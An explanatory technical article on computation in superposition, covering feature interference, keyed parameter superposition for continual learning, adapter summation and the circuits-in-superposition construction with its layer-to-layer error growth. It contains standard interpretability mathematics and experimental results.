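# Compressing many small neural networks into one network through superposition

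## The problem: more small networks than there are neurons for

An artificial neural network is a function made of many simple units called neurons. If a network does several unrelated jobs and each job has its own neurons, the number of neurons limits the number of jobs. Computation in superposition lets the jobs share neurons. Many small networks, each with its own inputs and outputs, occupy one larger network, and this works as long as only a few of them are in use at any one time. The subject is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks run. A language model that computed this way could contain far more separate mechanisms than neurons, and a researcher who examined its neurons one at a time would find each taking part in many unrelated mechanisms.

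### Neurons, layers and features

A neuron takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a fixed number called its weight, adds up the products, adds a fixed number called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. In most of this literature that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, it outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical operation AND. A neuron's output for a particular list of inputs is called its activation.

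A layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same list. A layer of D neurons produces D activations, which form the next layer's input list. A plain stack of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. D × D weights connect two consecutive layers of D neurons, one for each pair of neurons. These weights do not change with the input. Training normally sets them, but a researcher can also calculate them by hand to show that a network of a given size can perform a task.

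Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain MLP layers but connect them differently. A list of numbers called the residual stream passes through the whole network, and each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back to it. No ReLU acts on the stream's entries one by one, so nothing makes a single entry special. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore use the word "neuron" in *Toy Models of Superposition* only where an activation function singles out individual entries.

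A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French or mentions a dog. Elhage and colleagues admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, but the mathematics uses only the feature's value, a number that is usually zero when the property is absent. The D activations of a layer are the coordinates of a point in D-dimensional space, and each feature has a direction in that space. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction fᵢ, the layer's activations are the sum x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + …, and a neuron in the next layer can read a feature linearly, which means recovering its value by taking a suitable weighted sum of the activations.

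### Storing more features than there are neurons

A space of D dimensions has room for only D directions at right angles to one another. If there are more than D features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others. This unwanted signal is called interference, and superposition means accepting it in order to represent more features.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two neurons have to hold the amounts of red, green and blue. Red gets the direction (1, 0), green gets (−1/2, √3/2) and blue gets (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. To read a colour, one multiplies the two activations by the matching coordinates of that colour's direction and adds the products. A colour present at full strength contributes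 1 to its own reading and −1/2 to each of the others.

| Colours present | Readings (red, green, blue) | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| red and green | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| red, green and blue | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one colour present, the ReLU removes the interference completely. With two, the right colours come through at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel and both neurons are at zero, as they would be for black. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that no method of reading the activations can distinguish all three colours from black, because the activations are identical. So the scheme depends on sparsity, meaning that most features must be zero on most inputs.

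Trained networks do learn such arrangements. The idea was already some years old when Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80 per cent of the time, they kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

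Superposition works better in high dimensions than a two-dimensional example suggests. In a space with many dimensions D, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/√D, or 0.03 for D = 1,000. Suppose ten features are active with value 1. Their contributions to the reading of an eleventh feature have random signs and partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so the total is about √10 × 0.03, or 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1.

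How many features fit? Linsefors (2024), in *Some costs of superposition*, gives a rough count. For m features in D neurons she takes the overlap between any two to be √(8 ln m / D), a figure she derives from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting nearly perpendicular directions into a space. With k features active, the noise is √k times as large. It has to stay below the signal, which is 1, and this gives k < D/(8 ln m), or equivalently m < exp(D/(8k)). Now let the features come in T sets of d, with at most z sets active at once. Then m = Td and k = zd, and the condition becomes

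T < (1/d) · exp(D/(8zd)).

The number of sets grows exponentially with the width of the layer and falls very fast as more of them are active together. For D = 1,000 and d = 4, the formula allows about nine trillion sets if one is active at a time, 1.5 million for two, 620 for four and 130 for five. The last figure can't be the true limit, because 1,000 neurons can hold 250 sets of four with no overlap. A reader of Linsefors's essay objected similarly that for 100 features in 100 neurons, the formula allows fewer than three active features, though each feature could have its own neuron. Linsefors had called the mathematics "very hand-wavey", and in reply to comments she conceded that it treats a worst-case overlap as typical. For 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, her figure for the overlap is 0.27, almost nine times that of two random directions. The formula is useful for estimating how the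 number of sets grows, but not for exact numbers.

There are now also proved bounds, which allow fewer features to be active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, require one fixed linear reading per feature that is accurate on every input with at most k active features. A width of order k² log m is enough for this, and nearly that much is necessary. The number of features is still exponential in D, but the exponent shrinks as 1/k², compared with 1/k in Linsefors's result. The random-walk argument describes a typical input, whereas a guarantee for every input has to cover the case where all k overlaps have the same sign and add up in full. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for readings that pass through a ReLU. With well-chosen directions, they can tell which features are on for almost all patterns of up to about D/log m active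 features, but they can do so for every pattern only up to about √D active features.

More sophisticated decoding would do better. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers the features exactly from a width of only about k log(m/k), but it has to solve an optimisation problem for each input. A neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can make little direct use of a value that no weighted sum can extract.

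### From storing values to computing with them

Independent computation on stored features is "much more difficult and costly" than storing them, according to *Rotations in superposition*, a report on a hand-coded test. The report describes the belief that a network can also run exponentially many independent computations as common but mistaken. In the best general construction so far, the number of small networks that fit grows roughly as the square of D/d, not exponentially.

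Part of the reason is that a feature with the value zero causes no interference when it is only stored, because it adds nothing to the activations, but the weights that would process it can still produce noise. Those weights are in the weight matrix on every input and act on any stray signal that reaches them. The results must also be in a form that the next layer can read, which adds further interference. Linsefors expected the noise to grow from layer to layer unless some mechanism corrected it, and she did not know what that mechanism would be or how much of the network it would take up.

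Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out an answer for features that are either 0 or 1. The task is to compute the AND of every pair among m inputs, of which only a few are on. The plain solution uses one neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. In their construction, each neuron has a weight of 1 on a random subset of the inputs, a weight of 0 on the rest and a bias of −1, so it outputs 0 unless at least two inputs in its subset are on. The average of all the neurons whose subsets contain both input 1 and input 2 approximates the AND of those inputs. If only those two inputs are on, every neuron in the group outputs 1. If input 1 is on but input 2 is off, a neuron gives a false 1 when its subset includes another active input, but few subsets do, so the average stays near 0. For a fixed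 number of active inputs, the number of neurons needed grows only as log⁸ m / ε², where ε is the permitted error. However, this is fewer than the plain solution needs only when m is enormous. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ of a million, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. At an error of 0.1, and with the unspecified constant in the formula set to 1, that means 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as the plain solution would use.

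A single layer of gates cannot compute much, but chaining layers brings the noise back. Each AND is slightly wrong, and the error passes to the next layer and can grow exponentially over many layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore place a correction layer between each layer of gates and the next. It takes the shared encoding and returns an encoding of the same values with much less interference. This is possible because every true value is 0 or 1, and a layer of ReLUs can round towards them. With correction layers, a network of width D can imitate a Boolean computation of width about D^1.5, even a very deep one, though it needs twice as many layers and fails on a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch with supporting material in draft. Rounding does not help when values can lie anywhere on a continuous scale, as they can in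 most of what neural networks compute.

### The packing problem

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) then replaced the logic gate with an arbitrary small network. Here a "circuit" is one of the small networks to be packed, with its own inputs, weights and outputs. This is narrower than the usual meaning in interpretability, where a circuit can be any part of a network that carries out some recognisable job. In the simplest version of the problem, there are T circuits, each with L layers of d neurons. The large network also has L layers, with D neurons in each, and D is smaller than Td, so a layer has too few neurons to give every circuit its own. On any one input, at most z circuits are active, meaning that they receive a nonzero input. The circuits' weights are given, and the task is to choose weights for the large network so that it performs the computations of all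 T circuits.

Success means that the output of each active circuit can be read linearly from the last layer of the large network with small error. More exactly, for every circuit t there must be a fixed table of weights Uₜ, with d rows and D columns, such that

Uₜ · (activations of the large network) ≈ outputs of circuit t,

with each of the d numbers off by less than some small ε. The same Uₜ has to serve for every input, whichever other circuits happen to be active, and for an inactive circuit it should return values close to zero. Hänni and colleagues use this standard for their Boolean features and explain why a looser one will not do. One could ask only that some threshold separate the inputs on which a feature is on from those on which it is off. But the gap between the two groups may then be vanishingly small, and they show that two features can pass this test while no further MLP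 layer makes their AND pass it.

The baseline layout gives each circuit its own d neurons per layer. No weights connect the neurons of different circuits, so the circuits don't interfere. A network with D neurons per layer can hold D/d circuits this way. With the sizes in *Rotations in superposition*, D = 1,000 and d = 4, it can hold 250.

The dedicated layout leaves most of the large network idle. If three circuits are active, at most 12 of the 1,000 neurons in a layer carry any signal. A circuit of width 4 has 16 weights between one layer and the next, so 250 circuits use 4,000 of the million weights available, and the other 99.6 per cent are zero. If the number of weights were the only limit, the large network could hold up to 62,500 circuits.

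The large network can use that room only if few circuits are active at once. If all T circuits were active with unrelated outputs, reading those outputs from the last layer would require Td independent numbers, but weighted sums of D activations can supply at most D. With only z circuits active, at most zd of those numbers are nonzero, and zd can be far below D even when Td is far above it. Two circuits can then share a neuron and seldom use it on the same input. However, the large network has to keep every idle circuit quiet in every layer while the neurons that circuit uses carry signals for others. In the hand-coded test, this was already difficult at about 500 circuits, twice the number that dedicated neurons allow.

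## Whole models stored in one set of weights and retrieved with a key (2019)

Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, trained 50 models in the weights of a single network, five years before Bushnaq and Mendel set out the packing problem. Each model was as wide as the network itself (d = D in the notation above), so the dedicated layout would have had room for only one. Their purpose also differed from Bushnaq and Mendel's. They were addressing catastrophic forgetting, which occurs when a network trains on several tasks in turn. Each new task overwrites weights that earlier tasks depend on, and accuracy on those tasks drops sharply. Cheung and colleagues wanted each task to have its own model without needing its own set of weights, and they named their method parameter superposition.

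### Storing and retrieving a model

Every model gets a key, or "context" in the original terminology. In the simplest version, the key for a layer with D inputs is a list of D random signs, each +1 or −1. To store a model, one multiplies all the weights that act on input j by the j-th sign of the key. The shared weight matrix W is the sum of the T results:

Wᵢⱼ = Σₛ W(s)ᵢⱼ · c(s)ⱼ,

where W(s) is the weight matrix of model s and c(s) is its key. To run model k, one multiplies the input x by key k, entry by entry (written ⊙), and then applies W:

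W(c(k) ⊙ x) = W(k)x + Σ W(s)(c(s) ⊙ c(k) ⊙ x), with the sum over all s ≠ k.

Multiplying by model k's signs a second time cancels them, because (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. Model k therefore contributes W(k)x, the output it would give alone. Every other model acts on an input with randomly flipped signs, so its output is noise.

For example, one neuron with four inputs can store two models. Model 1 has the weights (3, 1, 2, 1) and the key (+, −, +, −), and model 2 has the weights (1, 2, 1, 3) and the key (+, +, −, −). The stored sum is (4, 1, 1, −4). Multiplying it by key 1 gives (4, −1, 1, 4), which is model 1 plus (1, −2, −1, 3), the weights of model 2 with scrambled signs. If all four inputs are 1, the correct output is 7 and the retrieved one is 8. Without keys, the sum of the two models would give 14, an error of 7. The error of 1 with these keys is smaller than usual, but the typical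 error over all possible keys, √(1 + 4 + 1 + 9) or about 3.9, is still well below 7.

A network with several layers repeats the procedure at each one, with a separate key for each layer's input.

### The size of the noise

Cheung and colleagues derive the typical error from the same kind of random-walk argument that applies to stored features. Let w be the weights of one neuron in some other model, and let bⱼ be the product of that model's sign and the active key's sign for input j. The unwanted contribution is Σ wⱼbⱼxⱼ. Each bⱼ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average contribution over random keys is zero. In the square of the sum, every product of two different signs also averages to zero, and only Σ wⱼ²xⱼ² remains. If the D terms are of similar size, this is about ‖w‖²‖x‖²/D, where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The contributions of the T − 1 other models are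 independent, so their variances add up, and for models with weights of similar size

noise ≈ ‖w‖‖x‖ · √((T − 1)/D).

The correct output is η‖w‖‖x‖, where η is the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights in the wanted model. The noise is √((T − 1)/D)/η times as large as this output. With T = 50 models and η = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 for a layer with D = 128 inputs and 0.31 for one with D = 2,048.

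Cheung and colleagues assume that η is large. If the input and the weights pointed in unrelated directions, η would be only about 1/√D, and a single other model would produce as much noise as signal. They justify the method by the redundancy of ordinary networks: natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and one can usually remove most of a trained network's weights with little loss. Without such redundancy the method could not work, because 50 full-sized models have 50 times as many weights as the matrix that stores them.

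The individual weights are lost. With 50 models of similar size, the noise in a single retrieved weight is typically seven times as large as the weight. *Superposed Latent Autoencoder* (2026), which applies random keys to compressed images, explains why the result can still be usable. The keys don't change the total energy of the interference, but they prevent it from building up along any one fixed direction. A neuron whose weights line up with its input adds many small contributions of the same sign, while the noise terms partly cancel.

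The formula uses T, the number of models stored, rather than the number in use, because every stored model acts on every input. A stored feature, by contrast, causes interference only when it is active. For the noise to stay below the signal, T − 1 must be smaller than η²D, so by this estimate the number of models that can be stored grows only in proportion to the width of the layer.

### Kinds of key

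A key can be any rotation of the D-dimensional input space, not only a set of random signs, because a rotation preserves lengths and has an exact inverse. Cheung and colleagues compare four kinds of key, which differ mainly in how much storage they add.

| Key | What it consists of | Extra numbers per model and layer | With D = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational | a random D × D rotation matrix | D² | 4,194,304 |
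| Complex | D random complex numbers of length 1 | D | 2,048 |
| Powers of one key | the k-th power of a single complex key | 1 | 1 |
| Binary | D random signs | D | 2,048 |

Rotational keys are the most general, but in a layer with as many outputs as inputs, each key takes as much space as a separate model would. Complex keys add little storage themselves, but they require the network's weights to be complex numbers too, which doubles the basic storage. Binary keys work with ordinary weights, and most experiments in the conference version of the paper use them.

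### Experiments with tasks learned in turn

In their experiments, Cheung and colleagues trained one set of weights throughout and changed the key whenever the task changed, rather than training the models separately and adding them up afterwards. This works because a training step under key k changes W by the step that model k would have taken alone, multiplied by the key. Reading W with key k recovers the step, and reading it with another key turns the step into noise. When a new task begins, the weights that its key retrieves consist entirely of noise from earlier tasks, and they serve as random starting weights. Training can correct for noise already present, so the damage to a model comes from the tasks that follow it, and the first task is the hardest test because the most tasks follow it.

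The main benchmark was permuted MNIST, a series of tasks in classifying images of handwritten digits. Each task rearranges the pixels of every image in a new random order. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons each and trained on 50 tasks in sequence, for 1,000 steps each. Without keys, accuracy on the first task fell steeply as the networks learned later tasks, and extra width helped only a little. With binary keys, accuracy improved steadily with width, as the noise formula predicts. At 2,048 neurons, accuracy on the first task was virtually unchanged after the other 49. In networks of 256 neurons, rotational keys did best and binary keys worst, but the differences almost disappeared in larger networks.

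For networks with 2,000 neurons per hidden layer, Cheung and colleagues report an average accuracy over ten tasks of 61.8 per cent without keys, 97.6 with binary keys, 97.4 with complex keys and 97.2 with powers of one key. The preprint presents these as results after training on ten tasks, but the conference version presents the same numbers as averages over the last ten of 50 tasks. Either way, at most nine later tasks could damage any of the ten models, whereas 49 could damage the first model in a run of 50. In earlier work, two methods that limit changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks had reached 97.0 and 97.2 per cent. Keys therefore prevent most of the forgetting, but they improve only slightly on other methods.

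Results on permuted MNIST may also overstate how well the method works. A random rearrangement of the pixels is itself a rotation of the input space, and Cheung and colleagues suspect that in the early layers this rearrangement acts much like a key.

A second set of experiments replaced the sudden changes with gradual ones. The images, either MNIST digits or clothing pictures from fashion-MNIST, rotated slightly at each training step, completing a full rotation every 1,000 steps. The key changed every 100 steps, which gave ten models, and each rotation reused the same ten keys. Cheung and colleagues measured accuracy on upright images over 50,000 steps. Accuracy rose and fell with every rotation when the network had no keys, and adding keys made these swings much smaller.

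Cheung and colleagues then tried a new key at every step, which made 1,000 models. This still worked better than the network without keys but clearly worse than ten models. They give two possible reasons: each model received a hundredth as much training as before, and the models interfered with each other more. The noise formula, √((T − 1)/D), supports the second reason. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, it gives 0.07 for ten models and 0.70 for a thousand. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they blended each key with the keys for the steps just before and after, so that models for nearly identical angles shared some of their weights.

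In the last experiment, the five tasks shared the same ten output neurons, so the meaning of the outputs changed as well. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers, first learned the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection and then four further sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100, training for 20,000 steps on each. Without keys, accuracy on CIFAR-10 collapsed, as expected when the same outputs come to stand for other classes. A stronger baseline with a separate output layer for each task also lost much of its accuracy. With binary keys, the network lost almost none. This is better evidence than permuted MNIST because the images are more realistic and no pixel permutation helps to separate the tasks, but it involves only five models.

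The general limit on how many models fit in one set of weights remained unknown. Cheung and colleagues write that it probably depends on the network's architecture and the tasks.

### Keyed storage of fine-tuned models

*RanDeS* (Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of key to much larger networks. It addresses the common case in which many models are adjusted (fine-tuned) from one base model, each for a particular task. The method keeps the base model intact and puts only the differences from it into the keyed sum, so the noise comes from the adjustments alone and can't damage the base. The keys combine random sign flips, adapted from Cheung and colleagues, with a random reordering of similar layers. A short random seed can regenerate a key, so adding another model takes almost no extra storage.

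Researchers tested the method on up to 20 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each version was fine-tuned for a different image-classification task.

| Storage of 20 models | Average accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 94.2% | 25.84 GB |
| Base model plus sum of differences, no keys | 73.8% | 1.59 GB |
| Base model plus keyed sum of differences | 93.5% | 2.87 GB |

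The keyed version needs about a ninth of the space of separate models and loses 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. Sign flips alone, without reordering layers, reach 93.4 per cent. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the random signs with normally distributed random numbers in a test with eight smaller CLIP models, accuracy fell sharply. These keys are not rotations, because they stretch some coordinates and shrink others, and Zhou and colleagues think this disturbs the cancellation.

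### Where the key comes from

In all these experiments, someone has to specify the task before the network can run. Cheung and colleagues acknowledge that finding the key automatically would be better, but leave this to future work. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) identified the task from the input instead. Their network has fixed random weights, and each task has a mask that switches some of them off. To identify the task, they apply the average of all the masks and calculate which mask's share, if increased, would raise the output's confidence fastest. This worked for 2,500 permuted-MNIST tasks, and their method beat parameter superposition even though only parameter superposition was told the task. However, each task needs its own stored mask, which takes up space, and Wortsman and colleagues report that the identification fails when a network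 is confident about inputs from the wrong task.

The model that receives the stored weights can sometimes act as the key. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) took seven CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data. For each model, they trained an adapter, a compact set of weight changes, on the same task. They added up the seven adapters without any keys and applied the sum to every model. Over eight tasks, average accuracy was 90.06 per cent with the sum, 90.34 with each model's own adapter and 59.85 with no adapter. When they left a model's own adapter out of the sum, that model's accuracy was 59.91 per cent, so the other six adapters had almost no effect.

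Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) offer an explanation in *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*. One can reorder many of a transformer's internal coordinates, or flip their signs, without changing what it computes. Models trained separately are therefore likely to settle on unrelated arrangements, which separate the adapters much as random keys would. The explanation is incomplete, since Watanabe and colleagues also trained a single adapter that served all seven models with 89.34 per cent accuracy. Kawamoto and colleagues note that the exact sum, in its compact form, needs as many numbers as seven separate adapters, so it saves no space unless one compresses it further.

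### One model at a time

The packing problem asks for more than any of these methods provides, because several circuits may be active on the same input. Suppose one tried to run two keyed models together by adding their inputs. The result would be

W(c(1) ⊙ x₁ + c(2) ⊙ x₂) = W(1)x₁ + W(2)x₂ + noise.

The two outputs are added together in the same neurons. The keys act only on the input side, so nothing marks which part of the sum belongs to which model, and the ReLU acts on the whole sum. In the later constructions, each circuit is read from the shared neurons in its own way, and some circuits contain an on-indicator, a value that switches them on without an external key.

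A network can be trained to use keys to keep several signals apart. In *MIMONets*, Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2023) applied a different key to each of several images, added the results, sent the sum through one network and used a second set of keys to separate the outputs. On CIFAR-10, a network that processed two images per pass reached 96.93 per cent accuracy, against 96.82 for a standard network that processed one, with about half the computation per image. However, this method superposes inputs rather than networks, since every image goes through the same function.

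## The first general construction and why it failed over many layers (2024)

Bushnaq announced the general construction in a short online note before he had a proof of it. He conjectured that one transformer could do the work of T smaller ones with about as many parameters (weights and biases) as they have in total. Each input would have to use only a few of the smaller networks, and each smaller network would have to tolerate a little noise. The tasks could be unrelated. For example, one network might classify handwritten digits while another did modular addition. Bushnaq thought he knew how to choose the weights, but he had not yet calculated how errors would pass from layer to layer, and the construction later failed on this point.

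*Circuits in Superposition*, which he and Mendel published in October 2024, develops the idea for MLPs with a residual stream. Hänni and colleagues had averaged many unreliable neurons to get reliable values for logic gates, and the paper extends this method to any small network.

### Two widths instead of one

A network with a residual stream has two widths: the dimension of the stream and the number of neurons in each MLP layer. Here d and D are the dimensions of the residual streams, not the numbers of neurons.

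| | One circuit | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the residual stream | d | D |
| Neurons per layer | m | M |
| Parameters in total | n | N |

Each circuit takes its stream aₜ, multiplies it by a matrix of input weights, applies the ReLU, multiplies the result by a matrix of output weights and adds it back:

new aₜ = aₜ + Wₜᵒᵘᵗ · ReLU(Wₜⁱⁿ · aₜ).

The large network has the same form and the same number of layers. If each circuit had its own neurons and stream dimensions, the large network could hold M/m or D/d circuits, whichever is smaller.

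Bushnaq and Mendel also assume that every circuit tolerates some noise, meaning that random noise up to a level ε_max at the inputs of its neurons changes its later activations only slightly. If the circuits differ in tolerance, the least tolerant one determines ε_max. The circuits can otherwise do anything, and they can differ in size.

### How the circuits share the stream and the neurons

The residual stream is the easier part. Each circuit gets d random directions in the D-dimensional stream, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. They are the columns of a matrix Eₜ, and the space they span is the circuit's subspace. The stream holds the sum of all the circuits' activations, each written in its own subspace:

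stream = E₁a₁ + E₂a₂ + … + E_T a_T.

To read circuit t, the construction multiplies the stream by Eₜᵀ, the transpose of Eₜ. The result contains aₜ exactly, because EₜᵀEₜ is the identity matrix, plus a small contribution from every other active circuit, because random subspaces are only nearly perpendicular.

The construction copies each circuit neuron onto about log M neurons in the large network and averages the copies. If each circuit neuron were instead assigned to a single randomly chosen neuron, two active circuits could share one. That neuron would receive the sum of their inputs, and its output would be wrong for both.

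For each circuit, the construction randomly divides the M large neurons into groups of m. Each group joins the circuit with probability p = (m/M) · log M, so about log M of the M/m groups join. Within a group that joins, each large neuron becomes a copy of a different circuit neuron, assigned at random. Each circuit uses a new random division.

For example, let M = D = 10,000 and m = d = 4. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, so each circuit neuron has about nine copies and each circuit uses about 37 large neurons. With one dedicated large neuron per circuit neuron, the network could hold 2,500 circuits. With T = 10,000 circuits, there are four circuit neurons for every large neuron, and because of the copies, about 37 circuits share each large neuron. Copying increases the sharing, but two given circuits now rarely have more than a small part of their neurons in common.

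The weights of the large network in each layer are

Wⁱⁿ = Σₜ Vₜ Wₜⁱⁿ Eₜᵀ

Wᵒᵘᵗ = Σₜ (1/rₜ) Eₜ Wₜᵒᵘᵗ Vₜᵀ.

Vₜ is a matrix with M rows and m columns that has a 1 wherever a neuron in the large network is a copy of a circuit neuron and 0 elsewhere, and rₜ is the number of copies of each circuit neuron. Each product is applied from right to left. On the way in, Eₜᵀ extracts the circuit's d numbers from the stream, Wₜⁱⁿ applies the circuit's input weights, and Vₜ sends each of the m results to all its copies. On the way out, Vₜᵀ and the factor 1/rₜ average the copies, Wₜᵒᵘᵗ applies the circuit's output weights, and Eₜ writes the result into the circuit's subspace.

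Both sums run over all T circuits, whether or not they are active.

### Interference on the way in

Suppose that circuit s is active and circuit t is not. Circuit t should read zeros from the stream, but it reads EₜᵀEₛaₛ. The entries of the d × d matrix EₜᵀEₛ are random numbers of typical size 1/√D, so this stray vector is about √(d/D) times as long as aₛ. Let a be the greatest length of any circuit's activation vector, and w the greatest factor by which a circuit's input weights can stretch a vector. The stray signal at circuit t's neurons is then of order wa√(d/D).

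A large neuron receives many of these signals. It carries input weights for about pT = (Tm/M) · log M circuits, and each of those picks up something from each of the z active ones. This gives about zpT unwanted terms. They point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number:

read-in interference ≈ wa · √(d/D) · √(zpT) = wa · √( zTmd · log M / (MD) ).

A reader of the post asked why T appears in this formula when all but z of the circuits have activations of zero. The answer, from the exchange that followed, is that an inactive circuit adds nothing to the stream, but its subspace still overlaps with those of the active circuits, and its weights pass the overlap on to every large neuron it shares. A neuron that computes for 37 circuits therefore collects 37 times as many unwanted terms as reading a stored feature, which involves only about z.

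In the example with T = 10,000 circuits, setting w, a and the unspecified constant to 1 gives an interference of 0.12 for one active circuit, 0.21 for three and 0.38 for ten.

### Misfires on the way out

The other kind of interference comes from the shared neurons. If another active circuit uses one of the copies of circuit t's neuron, that copy may give a wrong value, which Bushnaq and Mendel call a misfire. They assume that a misfire is off by at most a fixed amount and that a circuit still works if fewer than some fraction c of a neuron's copies misfire.

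Each of the log M copies belongs to any given active circuit with probability p. The number of conflicts among the copies therefore follows a binomial distribution with z · log M trials, and its average is zm(log M)²/M. In the example this is 0.034 for one active circuit, so most neurons have no conflict at all. The probability that a fraction c or more of the copies misfire is less than about

x^(c · log M), where x = e · zm · log M / (cM).

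One can rewrite this probability as M^(−c · log(1/x)). As the network gets wider, x shrinks towards zero and c · log(1/x) grows without bound, so the probability falls faster than any fixed power of M. The number of circuit neurons that have to work, Tm, grows only as a fixed power of M, so in the limit none of them fails, provided zm · log M is small compared with M. The number of copies has to grow with M for this to hold however small c is.

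The argument applies in the limit, and convergence can be slow. With nine copies and one active circuit, fewer than one circuit neuron in the whole layer of 40,000 is expected to have three or more conflicts, but with ten active circuits the expected number is nearly 200. Bushnaq and Mendel acknowledge that all their error bounds assume very wide networks and that using the construction in practice would need more work.

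### Why capacity follows the weights

Since misfires vanish in the limit, read-in interference decides how many circuits fit. It has to stay below the tolerance ε_max, which means

MD ≥ (wa/ε_max)² · zTmd · log M.

Apart from biases, a circuit has 2md parameters in each layer, half of them input weights and half output weights, and the large network has 2MD. Multiplying both sides by 2 and by the number of layers L turns the condition into one about total parameters:

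N ≥ (wa/ε_max)² · zTn · log M.

For circuits with a given tolerance, the large network needs on the order of zTn parameters, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of parameters needed.

Solving the formula for T shows that T can be about MD/(zmd), again leaving out the logarithm. This limit grows with MD, the number of weights, whereas the dedicated layout is limited by M and D separately. According to the formula, with three active circuits and a tolerance of 0.25, a network with M = D = 10,000 can hold about 14,000 circuits with m = d = 4. Doubling both widths doubles the number of neurons and quadruples the number of weights. The capacity of the dedicated layout then rises from 2,500 circuits to 5,000, while the capacity given by the formula rises from about 14,000 to about 53,000, slightly less than fourfold because of the logarithm.

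This result is weaker than Bushnaq's conjecture, which had no factor z. Bushnaq and Mendel thought that further tinkering might remove the logarithm, but they doubted that any construction could use fewer parameters than the circuits have in total, because the weights have to specify every operation the network performs. They also expected all good constructions to reach roughly the same limits in very wide networks.

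The circuits can work together on a larger computation, with some taking the outputs of others as their input. A commenter asked how two circuits in series differ from one deeper circuit, and was told that a later circuit may draw on many earlier ones and may be active on a different set of inputs than any of them. For example, InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, has one detector for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right. These two fire more or less independently, and both feed a detector for dogs facing either way.

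### The error that the estimate left out

All these estimates describe one layer whose input is correct. To extend them to a deep network, *Circuits in Superposition* uses an argument by induction, which it describes as a "sort-of" proof. If the stream at one layer equals the correct sum ΣEₛaₛ plus a small error δ, the argument goes, then the stream at the next layer has the same form. Circuit t reads from such a stream

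aₜ + Σ EₜᵀEₛaₛ + Eₜᵀδ, with the sum over all s ≠ t.

The middle term is the fresh interference, which the error analysis estimates. The last term is the error inherited from earlier layers. The derivation includes this term, but the analysis never calculates how large it becomes.

Linsefors did that calculation. In a comment on the post, she reported that her result for one layer agreed with Bushnaq and Mendel's, but that the noise grew too much from layer to layer.

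Suppose that at the end of a layer every circuit's output is off by a vector of length η. For an inactive circuit, this means that it writes something of length η when it should write nothing. The T errors go into T random subspaces, so their sum has a length of about √T · η. In the next layer, each circuit reads its own subspace, which catches a share of about √(d/D) of any random vector. It therefore reads an error of

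√(d/D) · √T · η = √(Td/D) · η.

If the circuits pass noise on at about the strength they receive it, the error grows by a factor of √(Td/D) at every layer. This factor is greater than 1 exactly when the circuits are in superposition (Td > D). Inactive circuits cause most of this growth, because nearly all of the T circuits are inactive.

The noise tolerance that Bushnaq and Mendel assumed does not prevent this, because it allows a circuit's later activations to change slightly. If each of 10,000 circuits changes slightly, the total error is 100 times as long as the change in one circuit. The corrected construction has the stricter requirement that small noise leave an inactive circuit at exactly zero.

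Averaging over copies does not help either, although it was meant to deal with shared neurons. In the example with one active circuit, suppose that each of its four neurons has the value 1 and that output weights preserve length. The circuit uses 37 large neurons, each of which also works for about 37 other circuits, so about 1,360 inactive circuits have one copy switched on. Each of these circuits averages that copy with about eight that are off and writes a stray value of about 1/9 into its own subspace. Each error is small, but the squares of the stray values add up to about 16, compared with only 4 for the active circuit's correct values. After a single layer, the stray part of the network's output to the stream is already about twice as long as the correct part.

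Without copies, about four circuits would share each large neuron. About 16 inactive circuits would then each write a stray value of 1, and the squares would again add up to 16. Copying therefore spreads the error over more circuits without reducing the total squared error. The ratio of stray to correct signal is √(Tm/M) regardless of the number of copies, and it exceeds 1 when there are more circuit neurons (Tm) than large neurons (M). Bushnaq later traced his mistake to an output matrix that adds up a separate read-out for every circuit.

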